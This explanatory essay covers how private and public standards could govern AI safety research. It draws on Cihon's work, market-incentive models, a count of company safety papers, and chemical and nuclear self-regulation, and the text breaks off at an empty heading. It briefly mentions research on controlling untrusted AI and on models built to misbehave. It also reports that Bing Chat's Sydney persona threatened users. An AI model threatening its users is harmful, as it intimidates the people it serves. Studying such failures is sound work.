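# Private and public standard-setting for AI safety research

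## What is a standard, and what would a standard for AI safety research cover?

A standard is an agreed written rule for how to make, measure or do something. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join wireless networks and how carmakers check vehicle electronics for dangerous faults. There are also standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and committees are drafting more.

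AI safety research is scientific work on making AI systems behave reliably and keeping them under human control. Much of it happens inside laboratories and never reaches a customer, so it is unclear who would write standards for it or why anyone would follow them. Peter Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, that market incentives will lead companies to write standards for AI products but will probably not produce standards for safety in basic research without a deliberate effort.

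Standards professionals use a more exact definition than the one above. It comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary guide that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published and have since confirmed as current. The IEC's entry *standard* (2013), which reproduces the guide's wording, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A note to the entry adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Because AI safety is a young field, that note may matter more to it than the definition does.

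Compliance with a standard is voluntary, whereas compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. *Standards and Regulations* (2022), a summary report from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC write information technology standards, attributes this distinction to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Standards and regulations may deal with exactly the same matters, down to symbols and labels. Conformity assessment is the separate activity of checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard or regulation, by testing, inspection or audit. Either the firm itself or an outside body may do the checking.

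### Who writes standards

Standards range from private ones, which industry writes, to public ones, which governments write, and much of the important work happens between the two.

At the private end, a single company writes rules for itself. Cihon's example is Datasheets for Datasets, a form on which Microsoft's staff record the characteristics and possible biases of the data they use. Software can also become a standard without anyone planning it. So many researchers build AI systems with the free packages TensorFlow and PyTorch that both are now, in effect, standards. Industry consortia such as the Partnership on AI, which leading AI firms founded to work out best practices together, are a little closer to the public end.

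The next group is the formal standards organisations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of engineers whose standards arm wrote the protocols for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. ISO is harder to classify as public or private. It describes itself as a non-governmental organisation whose members are national standards bodies, not delegations of governments. But some of those members are wholly private in origin, some are private with a special mandate from the state, and some belong to the government. Government experts also take part in the drafting.

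Standard-setting can look like politics between governments. In *AI & Global Governance*, a July 2019 United Nations University blog post, Cihon recounts how China and the United States both sought to lead SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC set up in 2018. They agreed on an American secretariat, a chairman who was a US employee of the Chinese firm Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing.

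Government institutes are nearer the public end and publish voluntary guidance. The best known in this field is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Regulators are at the public end, and their rules carry penalties.

At ISO and IEC, broadly, national members appoint experts to a working group, the experts debate a text on technical grounds, and the national members vote on the result. Cihon observes that small changes of wording are often enough to reach consensus, which does not require unanimity. According to his blog post for the United Nations University, publication normally takes no more than four years from the start of work. He considers this quick compared with the OECD's data privacy principles, which took nearly forty years to gain substantive force. It is still slow compared with the pace of AI development. A voluntary code under WTO rules also keeps the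 process fairly open. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, standards bodies following the code publish their work programmes at least every six months and allow 60 days for comments from other member countries.

A text can also move along the range over time. Bell Laboratories created the C programming language and Adobe created the PDF file format, and both later became ISO standards. Cihon thought AI researchers might do the same, by working out a practice among themselves and handing it to an international body once they had shown that it worked.

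### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A standard begins to bind a company when someone with power over the company, often a customer, insists on it. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program* covers suppliers that work with personal data, confidential data or AI systems, and a new supplier cannot start work until it completes the programme's compliance checks. Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security Privacy Assurance SSPA Program v11 Overview*, a guide from a seller of compliance software, lists the certificates that version 11 of the programme accepted in place of an independent assessment. For sensitive uses of AI, these included ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. No law requires such a supplier to hold the certificate, but Microsoft's programme gives it a commercial reason to.

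Governments use their own purchasing in the same way. A project manager at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard in the request for proposals, write it into the contract and later judge the contractor's work against it. Cihon notes that managers have discretion over this and may omit parts of a standard that do not suit the project. Public buyers in the European Union have less discretion, since they must draw on European or international standards where these exist.

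The remaining route is law, and it matters a great deal how a law refers to a standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1 distinguishes three degrees of effect:

- The law mentions the standard and attaches no legal consequence to following it.
- The law treats the standard as a favoured way to comply. A firm that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities take the firm to be complying with the law. The firm may still choose some other way to comply.
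- The law makes the standard mandatory, which JTC 1 describes as an exception to the voluntary nature of standards.

Europe relies heavily on the presumption of conformity. The European Commission requests a standard from European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and following it gives a presumption of conformity. But JTC 1 found that comparatively few standards support regulation, and that countries follow no consistent process in choosing them.

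The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. This could be a powerful way to spread AI standards around the world, but only those for products and processes related to products. Cihon concludes that the agreement cannot help to spread standards for fundamental AI research.

### Network and enforced, product and process

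To explain why some standards spread with hardly any effort while others need inspectors, Cihon classifies standards by the incentives of those who follow them and by what they govern.

He distinguishes network standards from enforced standards by the incentives to follow them. Each party gains from following a network standard once others do, so it needs little policing. An enforced standard protects third parties at a cost to whoever adopts it. Each firm does better by letting the others bear that cost, so the standard needs monitoring or sanctions.

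He also distinguishes standards by what they apply to. Product standards set properties or tests for a finished product, while process standards set how an organisation carries out its work. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Network standard | Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced standard | CE marking | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

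No inspector has to enforce the Wi-Fi protocol, because a laptop that doesn't follow it can't connect to anybody's router. ISO 9001 describes how a firm should manage quality. A foreign buyer who knows the standard has some idea of how a certified supplier works without visiting the factory, so the supplier gains from adopting a standard its trading partners already recognise.

Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets European requirements for safety, health and environmental protection. National regulators can punish a false declaration. The mark is a reasonable example of how enforcement works for finished goods, although it is not itself a standard, and for many products the technical detail is in the harmonised standards behind it.

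ISO 14001 describes how an organisation should manage its effects on the environment. The benefits go largely to people who live downstream or downwind, while the firm pays for the audits. Cihon estimates that certification costs more than $100,000 in total for some facilities, yet firms held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. He takes this as proof that companies will sometimes accept real costs under a voluntary standard, but adds that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

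The boundaries between the cells are not firm. Certification is not limited to enforced standards, since firms also certify to ISO 9001, mainly as a signal to trading partners. Cihon classifies ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, as a network standard, although a company that neglects security also harms the people whose data it loses. Most safety standards involve a similar mix of incentives. An AI developer has its own reasons to want a system that works, but other people have reasons to want it safe that the developer may not fully share. It therefore seems best to classify a standard by which incentive dominates.

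### Robustness research and oversight research

"AI safety research" is a loose phrase, and two branches of it matter most here. Robustness research studies how to keep an AI system's behaviour reliable under unusual inputs, deliberate attack or changed conditions. One such input is an adversarial example, such as an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers create these images to find out how easily a system fails and whether a proposed defence helps. Cihon mentions CleverHans, a shared software library for this kind of test, and suggests that if developers widely adopted a routine check that included the library, the check would amount to a standard.

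Oversight research studies how people can monitor, understand, correct and stop AI systems, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. One problem in this field is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system on tasks whose results people cannot practically check often or thoroughly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that Cihon cites, discusses this problem. Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-line program and the engineer responsible has one afternoon to review it. A researcher might plant known faults in such a program, give half of a group of reviewers an AI assistant that flags suspicious passages, and count how many faults each half finds. The counts would measure how well people can supervise work they cannot read in full.

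### Standards for methods and standards for conduct

"A standard for AI safety research" could mean two different things, and arguments about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

It could mean a research-method standard, which governs how safety researchers measure and report their results. Suppose one team alters its test images slightly, tries one attack method, and reports that its classifier withstood 90 per cent of the attempts. Another team allows larger alterations, tries five methods, and reports 60 per cent. These figures don't show which classifier is more robust. A method standard would fix the size of the alterations, the attacks used, and the form of the report. For the oversight experiment, it might fix how researchers choose the planted faults and how much time the reviewers get.

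A standard for AI safety research could also be a research-conduct standard, which governs how developers train and test AI systems safely before release. It would apply to a laboratory's behaviour whether or not the laboratory studies safety. Cihon sketches one in which researchers complete a checklist before starting a piece of research, recording a precise specification of the system, the measures they have taken to make it robust, and their methods of assurance, meaning how they will monitor and control it once it runs. He imagines the checklist growing into a family of standards that define high-risk projects, set precautions for each level of risk, and cover certification and monitoring. In the most developed version, an outside body certifies the laboratory and verifies its claims, perhaps by watching in real time how it uses large amounts of computing hardware.

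The two kinds are connected, because a rule that demands extra precautions for dangerous systems is of little use until people can agree on how to measure danger. Cihon therefore proposes a second prototype alongside the checklist, a standard for assessing what AI systems can do. He compares it with ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support climate agreements but do not themselves limit emissions. He concedes that such a measurement standard cannot come before the fundamental research.

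His claim about markets, however, was mainly about conduct. He singled out an "enforced-process standard for safety in basic research and development" as the kind of standard unlikely to develop without concerted effort. The reasoning fits conduct well because a checklist takes up researchers' time and may delay a project, while the people it protects are mostly outsiders who have no contract with the laboratory.

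Distance from the market explains a lack of standards for methods much less well, because a shared measure has many of the features of a network standard. A research team benefits when others can compare their results with its own, and it benefits more as more teams use the same test. Researchers adopted ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, as a common test of image recognition without direction from an international standards body, even though academic benchmarks are very far from the market. So if good standards for safety methods are missing, there must be other reasons too.

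The case for outside help with methods therefore needs its own argument, and either of two weaknesses that Cihon mentions in market-driven standards might supply one. Firms may promote proprietary standards for private gain. In safety research, a developer could favour the test on which its own system looks best. A standard may also fail to spread because nobody wants to adopt it first. Both problems are plausible in safety research, but Cihon raises them about product standards, and someone would have to show that they also apply to safety measurements.

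### The claim about transaction distance

Cihon claims that, in general, the further the object of a standard is from common market transactions, the harder it is to create incentives for the standard without external intervention. He calls the practices furthest from these transactions "transaction-distant", so the idea can be called transaction distance. According to the blog post for the United Nations University, businesses prioritize the standards needed for market transactions, and safety standards for the rest of the AI lifecycle may emerge slowly or not at all.

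For example, a hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays can ask for test results on that system. It can also ask the seller for a certificate about how the company manages its development work, which is one step removed from the purchase. Internal deployment, the developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, is further removed, and the hospital may never hear about it. A training run for a model that the company never releases, or an experiment on whether people could supervise such a model, is more distant still. Cihon gives no scale for measuring this distance, so the ordering is a matter of judgment, though the two ends are clear enough.

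The claim describes increasing difficulty, which is weaker than saying that private standards for research can never arise. "External intervention" also includes more than state action. In the report, Cihon looks for concerted effort from the AI community together with outside stakeholders, and in the blog post he names governments, concerned businesses and civil society. If a group of laboratories agreed on a checklist among themselves, without a regulator, that would be evidence for his view of how such standards come about. This makes the claim harder to refute than it first appears, since almost any standard for research conduct will have had some organised effort behind it.

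Cihon judges that existing market forces as a whole are insufficient for fundamental research. He is right only if the private pressures that lead firms to adopt standards elsewhere fall short there. His report mentions three such pressures. The first is customer demand. Large companies follow standards because their buyers ask for them, and they ask the same of their own suppliers. The second is reputation. A firm that obtains an ISO 14001 certificate, for example, gains standing with environmental regulators. The third is liability, since following a recognised standard can give a firm some protection in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums. Cihon does not assess separately how strongly each pressure affects a laboratory.

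## How far does customer demand produce safety standards?

Customer demand tends to produce standards when buyers cannot judge for themselves what they are buying. A bank choosing a cloud computing company to store its records can easily compare prices, but it can't see how each company screens its staff, updates its software or responds to a break-in. Every company will claim to be careful. If the bank can't tell which claims are true, it has no reason to pay a careful company more, and that company may never recover what it spends on security.

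A certificate is a way around this. An auditor checks the company's practices against a written standard, and the bank asks for the certificate instead of inspecting the company. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, works like this. Cihon counts nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017 and lists Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the cloud providers that had adopted ISO standards for data security. Sellers can benefit too, because one audit may satisfy many customers. Since 27001 is a process standard, a company doesn't have to start certification again with every new product.

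The cloud company also buys services from contractors, and it asks them for certificates too because a careless contractor could lose the bank's records. Microsoft's supplier programme extended this practice to AI by accepting ISO 42001 certificates. A small firm several steps from the final customer may therefore hold a certificate that the customer has never heard of.

The standards that customer demand produces depend on what worries buyers. A management certificate shows that a supplier has procedures for handling risk, but not how a particular AI system behaves. Someone buying an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would also want to know how often the agent does things nobody asked for and whether a person can stop it partway through a task. Buyers have an obvious reason to ask for a test that could help answer these questions, but much less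 reason to ask how the developer ran an experiment on a model it never sold.

Buyers also depend on the evaluators who test AI products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that AI companies may prefer to hire evaluators whose tests are easier to pass. It compares this with financial auditing, where some auditors seem to have been too lenient for the same reason. A buyer who can't judge the product probably can't judge the test either, so demand for certificates may produce ones that are easy to get.

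### When laboratories have to agree among themselves

Laboratories might still write standards that no customer asks for, if they benefit from having them. Whether they succeed depends on who pays and who benefits. An example with invented figures for five laboratories makes the possibilities easier to compare.

Suppose the laboratories are considering a common format for reporting test results. Switching to it lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1, and each other laboratory that uses it raises that payoff by 1. If all five switch, each has a net gain of 3. A laboratory that refuses while the others switch gains nothing. This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. Cihon's example is the telephone, which is more useful the more people it can reach. The laboratories may need a committee to choose the format, and they may quarrel over the choice, because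 a format can suit some of them better than others. Nobody needs to enforce the format once they have all switched.

A shared method for testing robustness raises a different problem. Suppose it costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of the five laboratories and 15 to everyone else. A laboratory that develops it alone loses 6, although the five together gain a net 10 and society as a whole gains a net 25. The method is a public good, meaning that people can use it without helping to pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each laboratory would therefore like the others to pay.

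A rule for safe research might require laboratories to run risky experiments only on isolated computers. In this example, following the rule costs a laboratory 3 and gives each of the five laboratories, itself included, a benefit of 1. Laboratories benefit from each other's caution because they are exposed to each other's accidents. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, argued that reckless development at any AI company threatens the employees of all the others.

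If all five laboratories adopt the rule, each receives 5 and pays 3, for a net gain of 2. If one ignores it while the others comply, that laboratory receives 4 and pays nothing. If none adopts it, each gets 0. Whatever the others do, a laboratory saves 3 and gives up only 1 by ignoring the rule. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

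The table shows one laboratory's gain or loss in each case. Participating laboratories split the cost of the test method equally.

| | All five take part | It alone stays out | It alone takes part | Nobody takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting format | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Shared test method | 2 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Rule for safe research | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The figures for the test method and the research rule are almost the same, but the two differ in how easily the laboratories can make a deal and keep it. For the test method, a consortium can ask each member for 2 and agree that no work starts until all five have paid. A laboratory that holds out then gets no method, so its best choice is to pay. Everyone can see who has paid, and each laboratory pays only once.

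But the consortium will count only its members' benefits. If the method cost 25 instead of 10, society would still have a net gain of 10, but the laboratories would lose 5 between them and wouldn't develop it without outside money.

Signing an agreement does little to ensure that laboratories follow the research rule. Each laboratory has to keep following it where the others cannot see, and gains 2 by quietly dropping it. To prevent this, a penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors catch every breach, and 4 if they catch half. For this kind of problem, Cihon proposes an institution that enforces the standard and offers members a benefit it can withhold from everyone else. A consortium could try to do both, but its members would have to open their research to rivals or inspectors. A consortium can therefore solve the coordination problem alone, and can pay for a test method when the benefits to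 its members cover the cost, but it will probably need outside help to sustain the research rule.

Customers could in principle help enforce the rule by refusing to buy from laboratories that break it. But refusing burdens the customer and mostly protects other people, so each customer has a reason to leave it to someone else.

### What a provider earns from a safer model

A laboratory receives some of the benefit of safety through the prices its customers will pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of the AI supply chain, in which one provider offers a large language model to several competing firms that use it to cut their costs. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the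 provider's is assumed not to.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Leaving aside fees, Tsoy writes an agency's cost for each unit it produces as:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much extra the agency pays when safety training falls short. The agency contributes *k* training examples and the provider contributes *n*. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's examples carry over to the agency's work, and β reflects how quickly additional examples reduce accidents.

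A safer model saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge more for it. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly. But the provider pays the whole cost of its own training and gets only a share of the agencies' gains, because it has to bargain for its fee.

The shortfall is easiest to see when the agencies pay by subscription and still do some training themselves. The provider then chooses a level of safety training n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)), where *m* is the number of agencies, φ is the provider's bargaining power, and λ and λₚ are the costs of one training example to an agency and to the provider. The level that would maximise the industry's total profit has the same formula without φ, so if φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does only about a quarter of that amount. The agencies would all gain by paying the provider to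 do more, but bargaining separately over fees doesn't lead them to do so.

The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because lower costs help each of them win business from its rivals. When the provider does so much training that the agencies do none, bargaining and competition have opposite effects on safety investment. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

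Tsoy then considers several kinds of regulation. A minimum safety level for the agencies' finished chatbots changes nothing if the market already meets it. A higher minimum makes the chatbots safer and never reduces the provider's training, but agencies may give up the model if the minimum is too strict. If an audit requires moderately more training from the provider, the agencies cut back their own training to match and the chatbots end up no safer, though the industry saves money because one round of training serves every agency. A more demanding audit makes the chatbots safer, but it may drive the provider out of the market.

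Fines for accidents increase safety training and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both training and profits, but the government has to fund them and choose the right recipient. While the agencies are still training, a subsidy improves safety only if it goes to them. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes neither investment nor profit, since the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

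These results are theoretical, and Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Its setting is also fairly favourable to the market, because the firms that pay for the AI are the ones that lose money when it fails, yet a provider can still underinvest. A provider would presumably capture a much smaller share of the benefit from an oversight experiment whose results helped its competitors and the public, although Tsoy does not model such research.

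The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats weak incentives for safety as a market failure. Competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, and developers have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or borne by third parties. A hospital that renews its contract every year, for example, has little reason to pay for protection against a harm that might appear in ten years, and it can't charge the other people who would benefit from that protection.

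### What three AI companies chose to publish

Counting what companies publish is one way to look for gaps in safety research that arguments about incentives can't measure. Delaney and colleagues did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covering January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to find preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

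They also judged what reasons companies had for pursuing each category, looking at reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. Usefulness is the closest of these to customer demand.

| Research category | Papers | Likely effect on the usefulness of products |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
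| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May show developers how to improve capabilities |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some remedies would limit what systems can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | Reduces false outputs |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
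| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Helps agents to work together |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected three of the rare categories to remain unattractive to companies. Model organisms bring little immediate profit, and a company that publicises a deliberately deceptive model may alarm people. In multi-agent safety, it is often unclear whose system is to blame when several interact badly. Safety by design requires long-term work on alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's advanced systems. Delaney and colleagues thought that progress in these three areas might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academics.

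The results only loosely fit the idea that companies study what improves their products. Honesty would be very valuable to customers, yet only three papers address it. There are 19 on interpretability, which has a less direct commercial benefit, and most of them come from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. They also relied on their own judgment of the incentives, without an independent measure, so the study is weak evidence about why companies chose their topics.

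The count leaves out research that companies kept private and some that they published. The search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind for how AI systems behave towards each other, so the zero for multi-agent safety understates the work under way. The figures also cover an earlier period, so they can't establish which topics companies neglect in 2026.

### Which safety research pays for itself

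The market could plausibly do better than this suggests, because an unsafe AI system is often a bad product. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds or edit its software will want an agent that copes with strange requests, reports accurately what it has done and stops on command, and it may well pay more for one.

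Research on human feedback is a good example of safety work that also serves customers. In the basic technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers originally developed this technique for safety, but it also made models much more helpful, which is probably a large part of why companies have kept working on it.

Robustness research can similarly pay for itself. Delaney and colleagues call it key to further commercial use of AI, because it lets customers use AI where failures have serious consequences. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which harmed the company's reputation at launch when its alter ego, Sydney, threatened users. A more robust system would have avoided this.

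Some oversight research should appeal to buyers too. In one technique for controlling untrusted AI systems, a weaker but trusted model screens code from a stronger one and flags possible backdoors for a person to review. This would be clearly useful to businesses that use coding agents. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three companies, but they expected the companies to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising.

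Customer demand is likely to support research on resisting attacks and unusual inputs, reducing false statements, monitoring agents as they work, and helping people approve or stop agents' actions. It supports research with distant benefits much less reliably. One example is debate, a technique in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate might eventually help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but in 2024 it was too undeveloped to improve the products on sale. Other research could make products less attractive. Some methods for curbing power-seeking would limit an agent's ability to plan and pursue goals, which is much of what buyers want from it.

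Research that pays for itself may still not lead to a standard. Robustness findings are more valuable to a company while its competitors don't have them. Publishing them can also help attackers, which Delaney and colleagues thought made companies especially likely to keep this work private. But a research-method standard requires researchers to disclose at least how they test their systems.

Buyers might push for that disclosure because they want to compare agents from different developers. The safety standard their demand seems most likely to produce is a shared test for finished agents, which could borrow methods from robustness and oversight research. But a developer could pass such a test without following any particular rule for safe research.

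## Does concern for reputation reach research that customers never see?

A developer whose products satisfy its customers may still care what regulators, investors, journalists and the engineers it hopes to hire think of it. All of them can harm a company they consider careless, and they may object to its conduct long before it had a product to sell. Concern for reputation could therefore support a rule for safe training and testing that customers have little reason to demand.

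Concern for reputation can deter a laboratory from skipping a safety check before a risky experiment only if someone outside would find out, would know which laboratory did it, and could respond in a way that hurts the laboratory, for example by refusing to work there or charging it more for insurance. If any of these conditions is missing, skipping the check saves time and brings no penalty. Research inside a company usually fails the first condition. People who live near a chemical plant may smell a leak, but nobody outside a laboratory will notice a skipped check unless the laboratory admits it or the experiment damages something elsewhere.

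Even when outsiders see harm, they may blame a whole industry instead of one firm. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Shared blame gives firms a reason to write a common code. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. But each firm can also benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others. The chemical and nuclear industries both tried to solve this problem, with quite different results.

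### The chemical industry's code

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of uninvolved chemical companies. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

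The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. These were process standards, which required a firm to keep reducing its waste but did not set an amount. A firm could therefore comply by redesigning its production or, as King and Lenox note, by using less paper in its offices.

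Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Some scholars thought informal influence might be enough. Executives could embarrass laggards at meetings, firms could learn from each other, and new values might spread. Others expected poor performers to join for the sake of appearances and then do little, since outsiders might not be able to tell them from other members.

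King and Lenox tested these predictions using the toxic emissions figures that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They first calculated each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity:

E = Σ w × e

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the facility released, and *w* is one divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that requires an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated E*, the emissions expected that year from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. The standardized difference E − E* shows whether a facility is dirtier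 than its peers. A firm improved in relative terms if its average score across all its facilities fell from one year to the next.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, which fits the idea that they had more reputation to protect. They also polluted more for their size and sector. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, and more confident that it did not speed up their improvement.

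The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, however, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined.

The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also has no data on other things the codes covered, such as worker accidents. Members were more positive about the programme, and the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that one of them, Georgia-Pacific, still considered it effective.

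Responsible Care later became stricter. Basta writes in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that compliance is mandatory and that the programme includes audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The disappointing results therefore apply to the early version, in which firms assessed their own compliance.

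### The nuclear operators' inspections

US nuclear utilities faced a similar threat to their shared reputation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of any one utility affected all the others.

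INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a badly run plant looks like. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against objectives more demanding than the legal minimum. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and relied on peer pressure.

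That pressure can be considerable. In slides for a talk at Stanford, James Ellis listed numerical grades, follow-up and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, though as a former chief executive of INPO he was not a neutral judge. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, INPO can also take a problem to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a plant shutdown. Some utilities resisted in the first five years, after which a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority.

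The public sees none of these evaluations. GAO found that INPO gave its reports to member utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer. The NRC's inspectors at each plant could read them but were not supposed to take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO officials argued that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid. The evaluations therefore shape a plant's reputation among a small group of people who understand reactors and can penalize the utility for running one badly.

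Secrecy can keep the public from learning about safety problems, though. When INPO had already warned the industry about a problem, the NRC sometimes decided not to issue its own public notice. GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years and recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

INPO's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives a detailed and favourable account of self-regulation after Three Mile Island. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology associated INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, and writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979. But serious accidents are rare, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members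 to compare. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout.

### Why outside inspectors matter

King and Lenox attribute much of the difference between INPO and Responsible Care to the NRC. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks losing the income from its reactor, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked only an uncomfortable meeting. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and impose penalties.

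The nuclear industry also had fewer companies to organise, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by sharing what it had learnt. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. But INPO meets all three conditions for reputation to work, and does so without involving the public. Inspectors see inside the plant, the report names the utility, and the insurer and regulator can penalise it.

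The arrangement also depends on companies having something to lose. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Most of the firms exploring new reactors have never built one, and Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told him that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture to support plans for fewer inspections. If INPO's effectiveness depends largely on the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken the culture the plans rely on.

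INPO is not easy to copy either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a commission recommended a similar body for the oil industry, but Petroleum News reports that the commission thought the industry was so fragmented that it would need to rethink the model. The commission also insisted on effective government regulation, because self-regulation by business has a very mixed history.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would harm the rest. In other respects they are much more like the chemical companies of 1989, because they compete intensely and no federal regulator stations inspectors in their laboratories.

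### What frontier developers have promised

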